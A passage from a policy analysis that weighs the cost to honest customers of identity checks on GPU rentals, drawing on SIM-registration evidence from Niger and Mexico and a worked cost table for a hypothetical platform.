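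The standard should include the burden on honest customers, which can be serious. In *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, Annan and Sanoh (2017) studied Niger's SIM registration rule and estimated that losing mobile service made a household about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming. In Mexico, the number of mobile lines fell by 7.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, though some smaller operators gained customers from the disruption, according to El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026). Many of the lost lines may have been spares. By late November, people had registered 104.1 million lines, 86.8% of the number expected, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026). Losing access to a large GPU matters much less than losing a phone, but a student or small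 company might still have to abandon a project.

The earlier example of a platform with 100,000 jobs a month gives an idea of the trade-off. Of its 100 harmful jobs, 20 were among the 2,000 above the memory threshold. The customers behind these jobs have already chosen to rent, so only the last two shares in the formula apply. We assume that each job comes from a separate customer, that a check costs $1.50 and that one honest customer in ten gives up.

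| Customers checked | Cost of checks | Harmful jobs prevented | Honest customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those above the threshold | $3,000 | 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6 | About 200 |
| Everyone | $150,000 | 6 + (80 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 14 | About 10,000 |

Checking only the large rentals costs $500 for each harmful job prevented. Extending the check to everyone prevents eight more, at about $18,000 each, and drives away about 9,800 more honest customers. If a trial found that 50% of the people stopped at the threshold gave up, rather than the assumed 60%, checking large rentals would prevent five harmful jobs a month at $600 each, which might still be worthwhile. If only 5% gave up, it would prevent one every two months, at a cost of $6,000, and drive away about 400 honest customers in that time.
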